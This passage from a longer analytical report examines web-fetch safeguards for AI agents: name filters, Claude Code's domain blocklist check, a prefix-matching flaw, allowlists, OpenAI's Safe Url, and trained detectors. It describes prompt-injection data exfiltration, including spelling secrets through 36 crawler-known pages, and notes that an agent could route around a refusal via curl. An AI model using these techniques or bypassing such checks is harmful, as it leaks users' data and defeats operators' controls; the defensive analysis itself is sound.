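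A company facing such a claim or a court order needs a remedy that works quickly and every time. Hood gave OpenAI 28 days. Retraining a model takes time and cannot guarantee that it will never produce a similar story when someone words the question differently. A filter that searches for a name takes minutes to write and will block that name whatever the model does. The number of other people affected depends on the name. A filter for "Arve Hjalmar Holmen" would probably affect no one else, whereas a filter for "David Mayer" affects hundreds of people or more.

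A filter that requires the full name misses a false story about "Professor Turley of George Washington University." Adding the surname alone would catch that story, but it would also block far more mentions of other people with the same surname.

The block also appears to go further than Hood had asked. According to Ars Technica, OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements, but users found that the filter stopped every mention of his name. A rule that required both "Brian Hood" and a word such as "bribery" would have spared most other people called Brian Hood, but it would still have blocked the true story that Hood was the whistleblower who exposed the bribery. Allowing the true story while blocking the false one requires a filter that analyzes what each sentence means, which is slower and makes mistakes of its own. Blocking the name avoids those mistakes, but it blocks true statements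 along with false ones.

Techdirt accepts that blocking names may be the cheapest way to avoid nuisance threats but considers it unsustainable. In its view, people who publish a chatbot's false claims without checking them should be liable. That would leave someone like Holmen with little protection, because neighbours can believe a false answer that nobody has published.

Under OpenAI's formal procedure, *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, anyone can now ask the company to keep inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or outdated information about them out of ChatGPT's responses. They must provide their reasons, proof of identity and links to chats where the information appears. OpenAI then weighs the person's privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest, considering their role in public life and the information's age and sensitivity. It relies on the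 evidence in the request and says it can't independently investigate disputed facts.

OpenAI's removal process is more careful than a bare list of names, and it targets particular information. However, the description of the process doesn't mention people who share the applicant's name or explain how OpenAI enforces a removal. A passport showing that the applicant is called David Mayer doesn't help a filter identify which David Mayer a later reply is about.

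Namesakes also have no part in the decision. The person who complains has a reason to press for a broad block, and the company has a reason to agree, since a defamation claim could harm it far more than a few missing replies. Other people with the name may never learn of the request. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) writes that OpenAI never contacted even him, although his name had caused errors for more than a year. He says American law has no established precedent for a right to be known, and asks whether people should have one as well as a right to be forgotten. Ramirez could at least rely on a statute that requires credit agencies to follow reasonable procedures for accuracy and to show people what is in their files.

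## Claude Code's check before it fetches a page

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a filter that acts before the agent opens a web page, whereas ChatGPT's name filter acted on replies. Claude Code usually runs on a programmer's own computer, where it edits files and runs commands. To look something up, the model gives the WebFetch tool a page's address and a question about the page. Before downloading anything, the tool sends the site's host name to Anthropic and waits for a response. A page can therefore fail to load because Anthropic has blocked the site or because no response came back.

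### The steps from address to answer

Claude Code isn't open source, but Shilkov (2025), in *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools*, describes what he saw when he inspected the running program in October 2025:

1. WebFetch cleans up the address. It enforces a limit of about 2,000 characters, changes `http` to `https`, and removes any user name or password.
2. It sends the host name to a service at `claude.ai`. For Shilkov's own blog, the service replied `"can_fetch": true`.
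3. It downloads the page. If the server redirects to another address on the same host, WebFetch follows. If the redirect leads to a different host, WebFetch returns the new address to the model, which must make a second call to open it.
4. It converts the page to text and cuts it off at 100 KB. A small, fast model then answers the question, and the main model gets only that answer.

The second call in step 3 starts again from step 1, so a redirect can't take the agent to a blocked host without a check. Step 1 would presumably stop sites that offer only unencrypted `http` from loading.

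Steps 2 and 3 use different connections, so a company firewall can allow one and block the other. Anthropic runs the service that answers in step 2, but the download in step 3 starts on the user's machine. *Inspecting Claude Code's Network Traffic with Linux Namespaces and MITM Proxying* shows how to capture the step 3 request and the full page locally.

Anthropic's *Data usage*, as of May 2026, confirms the check and describes some changes. Claude Code now sends the host name to `api.anthropic.com` and stores the answer for five minutes. Users can turn the check off with the `skipWebFetchPreflight` setting. Anthropic explained in September 2026 that the check otherwise runs even if the user has already approved the domain.

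By December 2026, Claude Code had another filter. Sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code now start in "auto mode", in which an Anthropic classifier, rather than the user, reviews most fetches. The classifier can also block a fetch, so it is another possible reason a page won't load.

### What Anthropic keeps private

Anthropic calls the list behind the check a "safety blocklist" but doesn't publish its entries, its sources or the rules for adding a domain. Shilkov, who called the exact rules opaque, guessed that the list covers obviously malicious domains and perhaps sites that forbid automated visitors or pose copyright problems. Anthropic's description of the check doesn't mention a way for site owners to appeal.

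In October 2025, a website owner could at least check whether Anthropic had blocked a site. Shilkov sent his query with an ordinary command-line program, without logging in, and got a yes-or-no answer with no reason given. Google's Search Console gives owners far more information.

WebFetch sends only the host name, not the path or the page's contents. This protects privacy, because a path can reveal what a programmer is working on. But it also means Anthropic can't block one malicious file on a large code-sharing site without blocking the whole host. OpenAI's link check, by contrast, uses the exact address.

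### Three failures that look alike

A user who learns that Claude "couldn't fetch the page" may be facing any of three problems:

| What happened | What it says about the site | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's list refuses the domain | Somebody or some program judged it unsafe, perhaps wrongly | Another source, or a person's review of the block |
| The checking service can't be reached | Nothing | Waiting, or opening the firewall to `api.anthropic.com` |
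| The local network forbids the connection | The network's owner doesn't allow it, perhaps without ever having looked at it | The network's administrator |

Trying an unrelated site helps narrow down the cause. If every site fails, the problem is probably the checking service, although a network with a strict allowlist would produce much the same result. If only one site fails, it's more likely that the service refused that domain or a firewall rule blocked it. Opening the page in a browser on the same computer helps distinguish the two, because the browser doesn't check Anthropic's list.

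The five-minute memory can make the test misleading. Suppose Claude Code checks `docs.python.org` at 10:00 and the service goes down at 10:01. At 10:03, a page on that site may still load, while a page on any new host fails. The user might well blame the new host rather than the service.

Anthropic documents the second failure, in which WebFetch requests fail because a network blocks `api.anthropic.com`. Affected users report an error message that the tool is unable to verify that a domain is safe. The message makes the website sound suspicious, though the site may not be on the list. There seem to be no public figures on how many users this affects.

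Companies that get Claude through another provider, such as Amazon Bedrock, are probably the most exposed. The check connects to Anthropic whichever provider supplies the model, and these companies' firewalls may have no reason to allow that connection. WebFetch can then fail on every page while the model itself works. The setting that turns off Claude Code's non-essential traffic does not turn off the check.

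Direct customers are less exposed than they were in 2025. The check used to go to `claude.ai`, so a company that blocked the chatbot's website could unknowingly break WebFetch. It now goes to `api.anthropic.com`, as do these customers' model requests, so a firewall that blocks that domain stops the whole agent, which is unlikely to be mistaken for a problem with the page being fetched.

### The cost of failing closed

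WebFetch refuses to fetch a page when it can't check the domain. If the checking service is unavailable 0.5% of the time, then 0.5% of requests fail whatever the domain, even if the list has no errors.

In this invented example, agents make 100,000 requests, 100 of them for harmful pages. The list catches 95% of the harmful pages and wrongly blocks one in 10,000 harmless pages, so it is far more accurate than the list in the earlier precision example. The service is down for 0.5% of the requests.

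| When the service is down | Harmless pages blocked | Harmful pages opened |
|---|---|---|
| Block everything (fail closed) | 509 | 5.0 |
| Allow everything (fail open) | 10 | 5.5 |

Failing closed blocks about 500 more harmless pages and, on average, 0.5 more harmful ones. The outage causes about 98% of the wrong blocks, so improving the list would hardly help. A more reliable service would help the operator more.

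With base rate *b*, an outage blocks (1 − *b*)/*b* harmless pages for every harmful one, which is 999 in this example. Failing closed is therefore worthwhile if opening one harmful page does more harm than losing 999 harmless ones. A longer outage increases the total harm under either policy but does not change which policy is better.

Losing 999 pages to block one harmful page may be justified for a coding agent, because the agent can often read passwords and private code, and it can run commands. But opening a harmful page doesn't always cause damage, since the model may not follow the malicious instructions. If only one harmful page in 50 led to real damage, that damage would have to outweigh the loss of about 50,000 pages to justify the check.

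The best argument for failing closed is that an attacker who can interrupt the connection to the checking service, for example on a shared wireless network, could switch off a filter that fails open at will. The share of harmful pages during such an outage would be much higher than usual.

An outage of the check concentrates errors even more than a bad entry for one host does. If the check is unavailable 0.5% of the time, it is down for about 44 hours a year. During an outage, the agent can't fetch any page it hasn't already stored, so it can't switch to another site.

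As a compromise between the two policies, the agent could keep a copy of the list and use it during an outage, much as Chrome falls back on its stored list, but the copy might miss recent changes. The agent could also allow only domains it had checked earlier that day, or ask the user, though asking doesn't work for an agent that runs overnight.

Turning off Anthropic's check is a cruder solution. It ends the false blocks, but the protection stays off after an outage unless the user remembers to change the setting back. Anthropic advises users who turn off the check but still need to restrict the agent to add permission rules for particular domains.

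### CVE-2026-24052 and the order of a domain name

Claude Code also keeps a short list of trusted documentation sites. In the modes where it normally asks the user before a fetch, it opens these sites without asking. NIST's *CVE-2026-24052 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes how an unrelated domain could pass as one of them.

The program compared addresses with `startsWith()`, which tests whether one piece of text begins with another. One trusted domain was `modelcontextprotocol.io`, so the host `modelcontextprotocol.io.example.com` also passed, although it belongs to whoever owns `example.com`.

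An attacker could have created a subdomain that begins with a trusted name, then used a prompt injection to make Claude Code send it a request containing a secret from the user's files. Claude Code would have sent the request without asking the user. Anthropic's blocklist would probably not have stopped the request, because the attacker could have used a newly registered domain.

GitHub rated the flaw's severity "high", at 7.1 out of 10. Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.111. Users with automatic updates already had the fix when the public warning came out, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-24052*. NIST published its entry on the flaw on 3 February 2026.

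The mistake is easy to make because people read an address from left to right, while control over a domain name runs from right to left. Whoever owns `example.com` can put anything in front of it, including another company's full name. Testing how the name ends is better but still not enough, because `badexample.com` ends with `example.com` and anyone could register it. A sound test accepts the trusted name itself, or a name that ends with a dot followed by the trusted name:

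| Host, if `example.com` is trusted | Begins with it | Ends with it | Equals it, or ends with a dot and it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `example.com` | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| `docs.example.com` | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| `badexample.com` | Rejected | Accepted (wrong) | Rejected |
| `example.com.attacker.example` | Accepted (wrong) | Rejected | Rejected |

The first test also rejects `docs.example.com`, which is part of the trusted site, so it makes errors in both directions. On a blocklist, the same shortcut would block innocent sites too. A rule against everything that begins with `example.co` would also block `example.com` and `example.coffee`, though all three domains may have different owners.

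Even when the check works correctly, it compares only domain names, so it can't detect that a domain has changed hands or that its owner lets strangers publish there. Miggo's *CVE-2026-54316* describes a later flaw in which Claude Code trusted a whole host where anyone can upload files.

### Allowlists in other coding agents

Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolated containers, offers an agent whose filter works without a central service. Docker's *Fetch Tool* documents two settings, `allowed_domains` and `blocked_domains`. The operator may use either one but not both, and neither is on by default.

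An entry for `example.com` covers that host and all its subdomains but not `badexample.com`. An entry for `.example.com`, with a leading dot, covers only the subdomains. The tool rejects a forbidden host before it makes any connection, and it checks every redirect against the same list.

Because the list is part of the agent's own configuration, an outage at a checking service can't block the agent's web access. The operator also knows who added each entry. But the operator has to anticipate every domain the agent will need. One of Docker's examples allows `docker.com`, `github.com` and the subdomains of `githubusercontent.com`. An agent with that list can read code on GitHub but can't open a blog post on another domain that explains how the code works.

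Docker warns that the filter compares only text. It doesn't look up which server a name leads to, and it can miss an IP address written in an unusual form. On direct connections, a separate check after the lookup blocks private addresses, which stops an injected link from reaching a company's internal servers. The same check also stops an agent from testing a website on the programmer's own machine until the operator allows private addresses.

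*Please add WebFetchSafe tool*, a user's request on the forum of Cursor, a code editor with AI agents, describes a problem with strict allowlists. The user's team runs agents in the cloud and restricts their connections so that hostile pages can't manipulate them. But people often ask these agents to make an app work like something in an article or a tweet, and include the link. The article can be on any domain, so its domain usually isn't on the list and the agent can't read it.

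In this case the user chose the page and wants the agent to read it. The allowlist doesn't account for that choice, so it treats the link like one an attacker planted. An operator could add a temporary exception for an address the user typed, although people can also paste harmful links without knowing it.

The team's workaround was a separate tool that downloads any page with a scraping service and has a language model inspect the text before the agent gets it. The user wants Cursor to build this in. It would make ordinary articles readable again, but the inspecting model could miss a well-made prompt injection. The inspection also can't stop data from leaking through the address itself, because the address is sent before the page is inspected.

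One request doesn't show how common the problem is, but the problem is consistent with what an allowlist is designed to do. It will be worst for agents whose users keep bringing in new links.

### What the agent needs from an error message

An agent shouldn't look for a way around a correct refusal, but it can sensibly retry when a service is down. If both cases produce the same vague message, the agent has to guess which one occurred.

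The guess matters in Claude Code because WebFetch isn't the agent's only route to the web. Anthropic points out that, outside the sandbox, an agent with permission to run commands can download any page with a program such as `curl`. The agent may fetch a dangerous page that way if it mistakes a safety refusal for a technical fault. It may also abandon a good source and tell the user that the site is unsafe if it mistakes an outage for a refusal.

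A useful message would therefore identify what made the decision, how much it affects (one page, one host or every fetch), whether a retry could work, and whether the agent may try another route. It should also give the agent something accurate to tell the user. For the three failures, messages could read:

| Failure | Possible message |
|---|---|
| Refused domain | "The safety blocklist contains example.com. Do not retry or download it another way. Use another source and tell the user about the block." |
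| No answer from the check | "The safety check is unavailable, so all new sites are blocked. This is not a verdict on example.com. Retry in five minutes." |
| Local network | "This network does not allow connections to example.com. Do not try to bypass it. The user can ask the administrator." |

The error codes in Anthropic's separate fetch tool for developers come fairly close to identifying why a fetch failed, but `url_not_allowed` still covers several causes. In the August 2026 documentation, Anthropic applies it to a customer's own domain rules, private addresses and robots.txt restrictions. A customer can change their own domain rules in a minute but can't remove a site's robots.txt restrictions. DNS already has standard codes for finer distinctions of this kind.

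Claude Code's limit on web searches has a better message. When a session reaches 200 searches, the agent gets a notice to continue with what it has found, because an ordinary error could lead it to retry. By December 2026, the notice also told the agent to mention the limit in its answer and, if it needed more searches, to ask the user to raise it. The user doesn't see the notice, only a search that did nothing, so any explanation has to come from the agent.

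An error message also has to be recognisable as an error. Before version 2.1.212, if the small model that reads pages was overloaded, its error text could reach the main model as page content. An agent could then have reported an Anthropic server fault as something the website had published.

Since late 2026, some sessions have used a second agent to read web pages. The main agent receives only the second agent's final answer, not its tool results, so even a precise error code is lost if the second agent reports only "I couldn't open the page".

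## Blocking links because they are unknown: Lakera and OpenAI

Unlike a blocklist, the rules that Lakera and OpenAI use require no evidence that a link is harmful. Lakera, which sells security software for language models, flags links to any domain outside the million most popular ones. OpenAI lets its agents open a link unprompted only if a crawler, a program that automatically browses the web, has already recorded the same address in public. Both rules can stop an attack before anyone has reported it, but they will also stop harmless links that are obscure or new.

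### Lakera's popularity rule

Lakera's *Malicious Links* explains how phishers can get a language model to pass on their links. They often register a misspelling of a well-known name, or put the name in front of their own domain as a subdomain. They can then plant a link to that domain in a document that the model will read. Suppose a bank's assistant searches a collection of documents before it answers a customer, and one contains a planted link to a fake login page. The assistant may copy the link into its answer, where the customer has good reason to trust it.

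Lakera Guard, which screens the text going into and out of a model, has a detector that flags any link whose domain isn't among the million most popular. A phishing domain registered this morning has no visitors yet, so the detector flags it even if no blocklist includes it. Kaur and colleagues found that the best-known filters miss most new scam sites at first, so this is an advantage. The detector doesn't catch phishing pages on popular platforms such as Google Forms.

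Lakera says the customer decides whether to block a flagged link, redact it or warn about it. The customer can also exempt domains by listing them, but can't adjust the detector's threshold. Lakera tells customers to leave out subdomains when they list a domain, so if Anna's blog is on a small hosting platform outside the top million, the customer apparently has to allow every blog on the platform or none.

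The list has a fixed length, so the detector must flag most of the web. In *Building a Resilient Domain Whitelist to Enhance Phishing Blocklist Accuracy*, Bayer, Maroofi and colleagues put new registrations at more than 200,000 domains a day, enough to fill a list of a million in five days. The websites of nearly all village schools and family bakeries are therefore off the list, however long they have been online.

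Popular sites get most of the visits, so the rule flags a much smaller share of *links*. Lakera doesn't name its ranking, but if it resembles Tranco, then going by *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI*, the detector would flag roughly one in six of the sites that AI search tools use. An agent that opens 60 links on different sites would lose about ten. If 100 of 100,000 links were harmful, the rule would flag about 16,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct even if it caught every harmful link.

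The rule suits the bank's assistant much better than a research agent. The assistant rarely needs to show a link to any site but the bank's own, which the bank can allow in advance, while a research agent needs links that nobody predicted.

### What popularity lists leave out, and whom they vouch for

Palo Alto Networks uses a popularity list only to exempt sites, so a good site missing from the list goes through the usual checks and will probably pass. Lakera's rule flags links to any site missing from its list, so every good site left out becomes a false positive. Such omissions are common, since popularity lists covered only about 38% of the domains in Palo Alto Networks' accepted complaints.

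Chiba, Nakano and Koide (2025), in *DomainHarvester*, built a program to find trustworthy sites that popularity lists miss. Every week, it starts from a set of trusted pages, follows links up to three levels deep within each starting site, and records every outside domain those pages link to. It then discards a domain as suspicious or neglected if its name servers have changed since the previous crawl, its certificate has expired, the site fails to load, or more than half of the links to it have disappeared. It also discards parked domains, which show only adverts or a "for sale" notice. A machine-learning model trained on these cases screens the rest.

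The program produced one list with a global focus and one with a local focus. Only 4% of the global list and 0.1% of the local list overlapped with six popularity lists, so someone who follows links from trusted pages soon finds many respectable domains that the rankings lack. Some of this gap exists because Chiba and colleagues designed the program to look for little-visited sites, and the figures don't measure what share of all good sites the popularity lists miss. Chiba and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that popularity lists under-represent regions where people don't speak English. An agent that works in one of those regions' languages would presumably lose more sources to Lakera's rule than an English-language agent.

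"Trustworthy" here means only that a trusted site links to the domain, somebody maintains it, and it does nothing obviously malicious. The program is also strict, since a bakery whose site was offline during one crawl loses its place on the list. That hardly matters if the list only grants exemptions, but a filter that flagged everything off the list would wrongly block these omitted sites.

Even a bank's website can be missing from a list of popular domains. Bayer and colleagues give the example of `franklinbnk.com`, the site of Franklin Bank, which was not in Tranco's top million although phishers frequently imitated it. If Lakera's rule were applied to that ranking, it would flag the bank's real site along with the fakes.

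A domain can also keep its popularity ranking after its owner lets it lapse, so a high rank doesn't show that the current owner can be trusted. In May 2023, Bayer and colleagues found that 465 of the top 500,000 domains in Tranco were unregistered because their owners had let them lapse. Anyone could have bought one for the price of a registration and taken over its rank. That is only about one domain in 1,075, but an attacker needs only one and can choose it. The count also leaves out lapsed domains that somebody had already bought.

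Bayer and colleagues built a safer list from evidence of ownership. They took 338 domains that phishers often imitate, generated 8.9 billion similar names, and kept those that the imitated company demonstrably owned, for instance because it had won them in a domain-name dispute or ran them on its own name servers. They did not accept the owner's name in registration records as evidence, because criminals could get around it. The resulting list had 17,215 entries. It helps clear the misspelled names that large companies buy to keep them from phishers, but it does not help small sites.

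### How OpenAI's check works

OpenAI announced a different rule in January 2026. It is meant to stop an attacker from getting an agent to put private data into an address and request it. The check has four steps:

1. OpenAI's crawler explores public pages and records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
2. When an agent is about to load an address automatically, a program compares that address with the crawler's records.
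3. If the same address is there, the agent loads it.
4. If it isn't, the system either tells the agent to try a different website or shows the user a warning and waits for a decision.

The warning tells the user that the link isn't verified and may include information from the conversation. OpenAI calls the mechanism Safe Url and also uses it in its Atlas web browser and in Deep Research, its tool for long research tasks.

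ChatGPT also seems to treat any address that the user types into a message as safe for that chat, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a security researcher's account of the accompanying technical paper. Cursor's users lacked this exception when their agents couldn't open articles the users had asked about.

OpenAI's check differs from Lakera's rule and from domain-level checks such as Claude Code's mainly because it applies to individual pages rather than whole domains. An old page on an unknown blog will probably pass OpenAI's check if the crawler has found it, but Lakera's detector flags it. A brand-new page on a famous newspaper's site will probably fail OpenAI's check and pass Lakera's.

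### What a match guarantees

The check relies on the crawler recording addresses without seeing any conversation, so a recorded address can't have been made up to carry something the agent learned in one. An address ending in `?data=` and the user's e-mail address will normally be missing from the crawler's records, so the agent won't load it unprompted.

OpenAI's guarantee covers only quiet leaks through the address itself. A page whose address matches can still be false, contain a prompt injection, or try to trick the user. For example, a phishing page that the crawler has visited can pass. A failed match means only that the address might contain something private, not that the page is harmful.

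An attacker can still learn some information from which public addresses the agent opens. Embrace The Red describes a trick from 2023 that still works in principle, and OpenAI's paper also discusses it. The attacker publishes 36 pages, one for each letter and digit, and waits for the crawler to record them. The attacker then uses a prompt injection to tell the agent to spell out a secret by opening the matching pages in order. Every address passes the check, and the attacker reads the secret in the server's log.

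If the agent chooses among *N* recorded pages, one visit reveals at most log₂ *N* bits. With 36 pages that is about 5.2 bits, or one character, so leaking an eight-character code takes eight visits. With 4,096 pages, each visit reveals up to 12 bits, so four visits are enough. The check therefore means that a leak that took one request now takes several, plus some preparation.

Embrace The Red suggests narrowing this channel further by having the system store each page for a few minutes or refuse to visit the same address twice in a session. Either way, the attacker would receive each letter only once, so "anna" would arrive as "an". The check also protects only the products that use it. When OpenAI added a first version in December 2023, it left out its macOS and iOS apps.

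### OpenAI's case against lists of trusted sites

OpenAI gives two reasons for not simply allowing well-known domains. The first is that many legitimate sites have links that redirect visitors elsewhere, such as `trusted.example/go?to=attacker.example`. A program that checks only the first domain approves the link, and the request ends up at the attacker's server. Requiring an exact match with a publicly known address prevents this in most cases, because the full address, including the stolen data, has never appeared in public.

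The second reason is false alarms. People visit many sites besides the most popular ones, so a strict list produces frequent warnings, which OpenAI thinks can train people to click through without thinking. This is a fair objection to a rule like Lakera's when an agent browses the open web. But OpenAI's check also raises false alarms, for new and unusual addresses rather than unpopular domains.

### Four harmless addresses

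The table shows how the check would treat four invented addresses. These results are inferences, because OpenAI's post doesn't explain how the program handles small differences between addresses or how soon the crawler records a new page.

| Harmless address | Probable result | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| A published article, `news.example/2026/bridge` | Match | The publisher has asked OpenAI not to catalogue its site |
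| The same article with a tracking parameter, `news.example/2026/bridge?utm_source=letter42` | No match | The crawler has found this version too, or OpenAI removes tracking parameters first |
| A page created an hour ago, `news.example/2026/flood` | No match | The crawler visits the site very often |
| A private shared document, `docs.example/d/8fK2qLx` | No match | Somebody has posted the link in public |

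If both domains are among the million most popular, all four links pass Lakera's rule.

The published article fails only if the crawler missed it or was not allowed to visit it. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT generated links* explains that ChatGPT asks the user to confirm every link to a site whose owner has asked OpenAI not to index it. A newspaper that blocks the crawler, perhaps over copyright, therefore causes ChatGPT to show a warning before opening the newspaper's own articles.

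Safe Browsing also looks up each address without its parameters, which works for a blocklist. But if OpenAI allowed an address because the version without parameters was public, an attacker could put the user's e-mail address in a parameter and the agent would send it. The safe method is to remove the tracking parameter, check the shorter address, and open only that. The agent would get the same article, since publishers usually use a tracking parameter only to see where a reader came from.

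The hour-old page will probably pass once the crawler has found it, so the check works worst for breaking news, new security notices and other pages that people want to read right away. A page that no public page links to may never pass.

A link to a private document should fail, because its address is a secret. Many sharing services give access to anyone who has the link, so a match means that strangers may be able to open the document. *The Silent Spill* (2026) studies such leaks and gives the example of an invoice whose address contains an access token that lets anyone who finds it open the file. If the crawler had recorded that address, an agent could open the invoice without asking. A private link that the crawler hasn't recorded should still pass if the user pastes it into the chat, under the exception that Embrace The Red describes, but it probably won't if the agent finds it in an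 e-mail.

### How often harmless links fail

Neither OpenAI's post nor Embrace The Red's account of the paper gives a match rate. OpenAI calls the cases in which Safe Url is triggered "rare", but it is describing attacks that have already persuaded the agent to send data, not estimating how many harmless links fail.

OpenAI scans websites to provide search results and uses the same knowledge to decide which links need approval, so a page that an agent finds through ChatGPT's own search has a good chance of matching. Links in e-mails and addresses that the model puts together itself probably fail more often. OpenAI's help page gives an example of an address put together by the model. A user who lives in London asks where to buy a car, and ChatGPT offers the link `example.com/car_search/London`. The link reveals the user's city to the car site, which is the kind of disclosure a warning is meant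 to catch, but most users would happily share that to get local results.

Developers who build apps inside ChatGPT have run into the same problem. In the forum thread *Verifying URLs used in apps*, one complained that users saw a warning every time they clicked a link to the developer's website, while the Booking.com and Uber apps appeared to show no such warning. The solution was to declare the website's domain in the app's settings and submit a new version. For these links, OpenAI has gone back to trusting whole domains, which is reasonable where the same company owns the app and the website.

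Users can also mistake a missing record for a sign that a site is unsafe. OECD's *ChatGPT Flags Republican Fundraising Links as Unsafe, Raising Bias Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, reports that ChatGPT flagged links to WinRed, a Republican fundraising platform, as potentially unsafe but did not flag similar links to ActBlue, the Democratic equivalent. OpenAI blamed a technical glitch. The entry doesn't identify the check involved, but an exact-match rule could produce this result without any political bias if the crawler had recorded ActBlue's donation pages but not WinRed's. Users had no way to tell such a gap from bias, and the dialog title "Check this link is safe" suggests that something is wrong with the site.

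### Whether warnings teach people to click through

OpenAI offers no data for its claim that frequent warnings make people careless, but the claim is plausible. Suppose a user gets five warnings a week, and one flagged link in 2,000 carries stolen data. The user will meet a real attack about once in eight years. A user who always clicks "open" will by then have learned from about 2,000 harmless warnings that doing so is safe.

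People don't ignore all warnings, however. The salesman who turned Sergio Ramirez away made the opposite mistake of trusting a false alert, and Rasmussen's impression was that most visitors turned back at Chrome's red pages for Immich's sites. Those pages fill the screen, and most people rarely see one. OpenAI's dialog appears during a task the user requested and offers a button to open the link. More people probably click through it, but that is a guess from its design.

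A warning helps only if it gives the user enough information to judge the link. OpenAI's dialog displays the URL, and a careful user would notice an e-mail address at the end of it. But an attacker can disguise the data. In Base64, a common way of encoding text, "anna@example" becomes `YW5uYUBleGFtcGxl`, which looks like the meaningless codes in ordinary links. The user could make an informed decision if the dialog showed, in plain words, which piece of the conversation the link would send. A system that could identify this data could also skip the warning when the unknown part of the URL was a harmless tracking code, which would make warnings rarer and more often right.

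### An agent with nobody to ask

A warning doesn't help when an agent runs overnight with no user to answer it. The agent must either wait, which stops the task, or open the link anyway, which removes the protection. OpenAI's other response, blocking the request and telling the agent to find another way, works without a user. Blocking does little harm when many other sites carry the same fact. But when the task depends on one particular page, such as a supplier's new price list, the agent can only leave a gap and report it.

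Several of these failures can be resolved without a human decision. The agent can remove a tracking parameter and recheck the shorter address, which is safe because that address must also be public to pass. It can retry an hour-old page at the end of the task, by which time the crawler may have recorded it. If typed addresses count as safe, the user can paste the important ones into the first message. If links are still blocked, the agent can finish the rest of the task and give the user a list of them in the morning. OpenAI's post describes none of these measures, so an operator would have to build them.

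A more drastic option is to make no live requests. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes a setting for users who face unusually serious attacks. In this mode, ChatGPT reads only cached pages, which are copies OpenAI has already stored. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains that no live browsing request leaves the company's network, so a website's owner can't learn anything from the agent's choice of pages. This also prevents the spelling trick with 36 addresses. Users don't have to answer warnings, because the agent has no live links to open.

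The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* reports that the setting switches off agent mode and Deep Research entirely, so the long unattended tasks that would benefit most from it can't run. Even with the setting on, hidden instructions in a cached page can distort an answer, and data may escape through connected apps. Cached copies also won't help with most of the links that fail the exact match, because OpenAI presumably has no copy of a page its crawler has never seen.

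## Trained detectors for web agents: URLGuard and WARD

Unlike Lakera's and OpenAI's rules, a trained detector looks for signs of an attack. Its developers train a model on examples of harmful and harmless addresses or pages, and the model then classifies new ones.

Developers add a separate detector because the models inside agents judge links badly, as the MalURLBench benchmark showed in January 2026. Kong and colleagues took malicious websites from public lists and disguised their addresses by changing only the subdomain, path and parameters, which an attacker can choose freely. The benchmark contains 61,845 disguised links, covering seven kinds of malicious site and ten everyday situations, such as tracking a parcel or ordering food. In each test, a model received a short message recommending a link and had to rate the risk. The twelve models accepted between 32.9% and 99.9% of the links.

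The lowest figure, for GPT-3.5 Turbo, is partly due to retesting. If a model accepted fewer than 10% of the links in one situation, the researchers rewrote the disguises for that model and tested it again. GPT-3.5 Turbo had accepted about 14% before the rewriting. The researchers also, oddly, told the models to assess risk with a personality test and a police interrogation technique. Most of the models, including GPT-4o and Llama 2, were already old in January 2026, so current models may well do better.

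### URLGuard and the missing harmless links

Kong and colleagues' remedy is URLGuard, a small model that checks each link before the agent opens it. They took Llama 2 7B, which Meta released in 2023, and trained it further on only 280 labelled addresses. Half were disguised malicious links from the online shopping situation and half normal addresses. They then tested URLGuard on the other nine situations.

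URLGuard accepted about 17% of the malicious links on average, compared with 98% for Llama 2 before the extra training. The researchers chose Llama 2 partly because it accepted nearly everything, so the gain over a more cautious model would be smaller. URLGuard accepted practically none of the malicious links in four situations, but 61% of those about music and 70% of those about the weather.

Kong and colleagues report no test of URLGuard on harmless links, in either the main text or the appendix, so its false-positive rate is unknown. A program that refused every link would have cut acceptance by 98 points, more than URLGuard did, but it would also have stopped agents from using the web.

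The 140 normal addresses in the training set make it less likely that URLGuard refuses everything, but they don't replace a test on harmless links it hasn't seen. The hardest of these would be links that resemble the disguises. Some disguises describe the site in ordinary words, and harmless news articles and blog posts often have similar addresses because publishers put the headline in the path.

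*Client-Side Zero-Shot LLM Inference for Comprehensive In-Browser URL Analysis* (Cohen, 2025) describes a detector that runs in the user's browser and uses a small language model to examine a page's code, behaviour and visible text. The test set had 100 malicious and 100 harmless pages, and some of the harmless ones had login forms and several scripts, as phishing pages do. With Llama 3.1 8B, the detector caught 94 of the malicious pages and wrongly flagged 10 of the harmless ones. At that rate, an agent that opened 60 harmless pages would be wrongly blocked about six times. Because 100 pages is a small sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%, but even 5% would be too high for a long research task.

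### WARD and ordinary-looking pop-ups

A detector can also examine the page instead of the address. *WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard model that looks for prompt injections in a page's HTML code and in a screenshot, taking the user's task into account. Its main training set has 177,585 examples, of which 90,802 are harmless. The researchers made the examples by inserting both malicious and ordinary messages into pop-ups, banners and chat boxes, so a model trained on them can't get good results by flagging every pop-up.

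Cao and colleagues also tested WARD on an agent attempting 802 harmless tasks on six websites, including a shop, a map and a forum. The agent took 7,605 steps in total. The larger version of WARD raised false alarms on 0.25% of the steps, or about 19, and the agent completed about two fewer tasks as a result. The larger version of an earlier guard, WebAgentGuard, raised false alarms on 13% of the steps and lowered the agent's performance by 7.9%.

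WARD did much worse against a new kind of attack in November 2026. For *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built 360 attack pages from screenshots of ten real websites, adding a pop-up to each, such as a notice that the user's session had expired. The pop-up's text looked ordinary, and only the hidden destination of its button was harmful. The button led to a fake sign-in page, a page asking for a permission, or a file download.

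The researchers tested two kinds of agent:

- A computer-use agent receives only a screenshot and clicks at a position on the screen.
- A browser-use agent receives a screenshot and a list of the page's buttons, links and input fields, and chooses items from that list.

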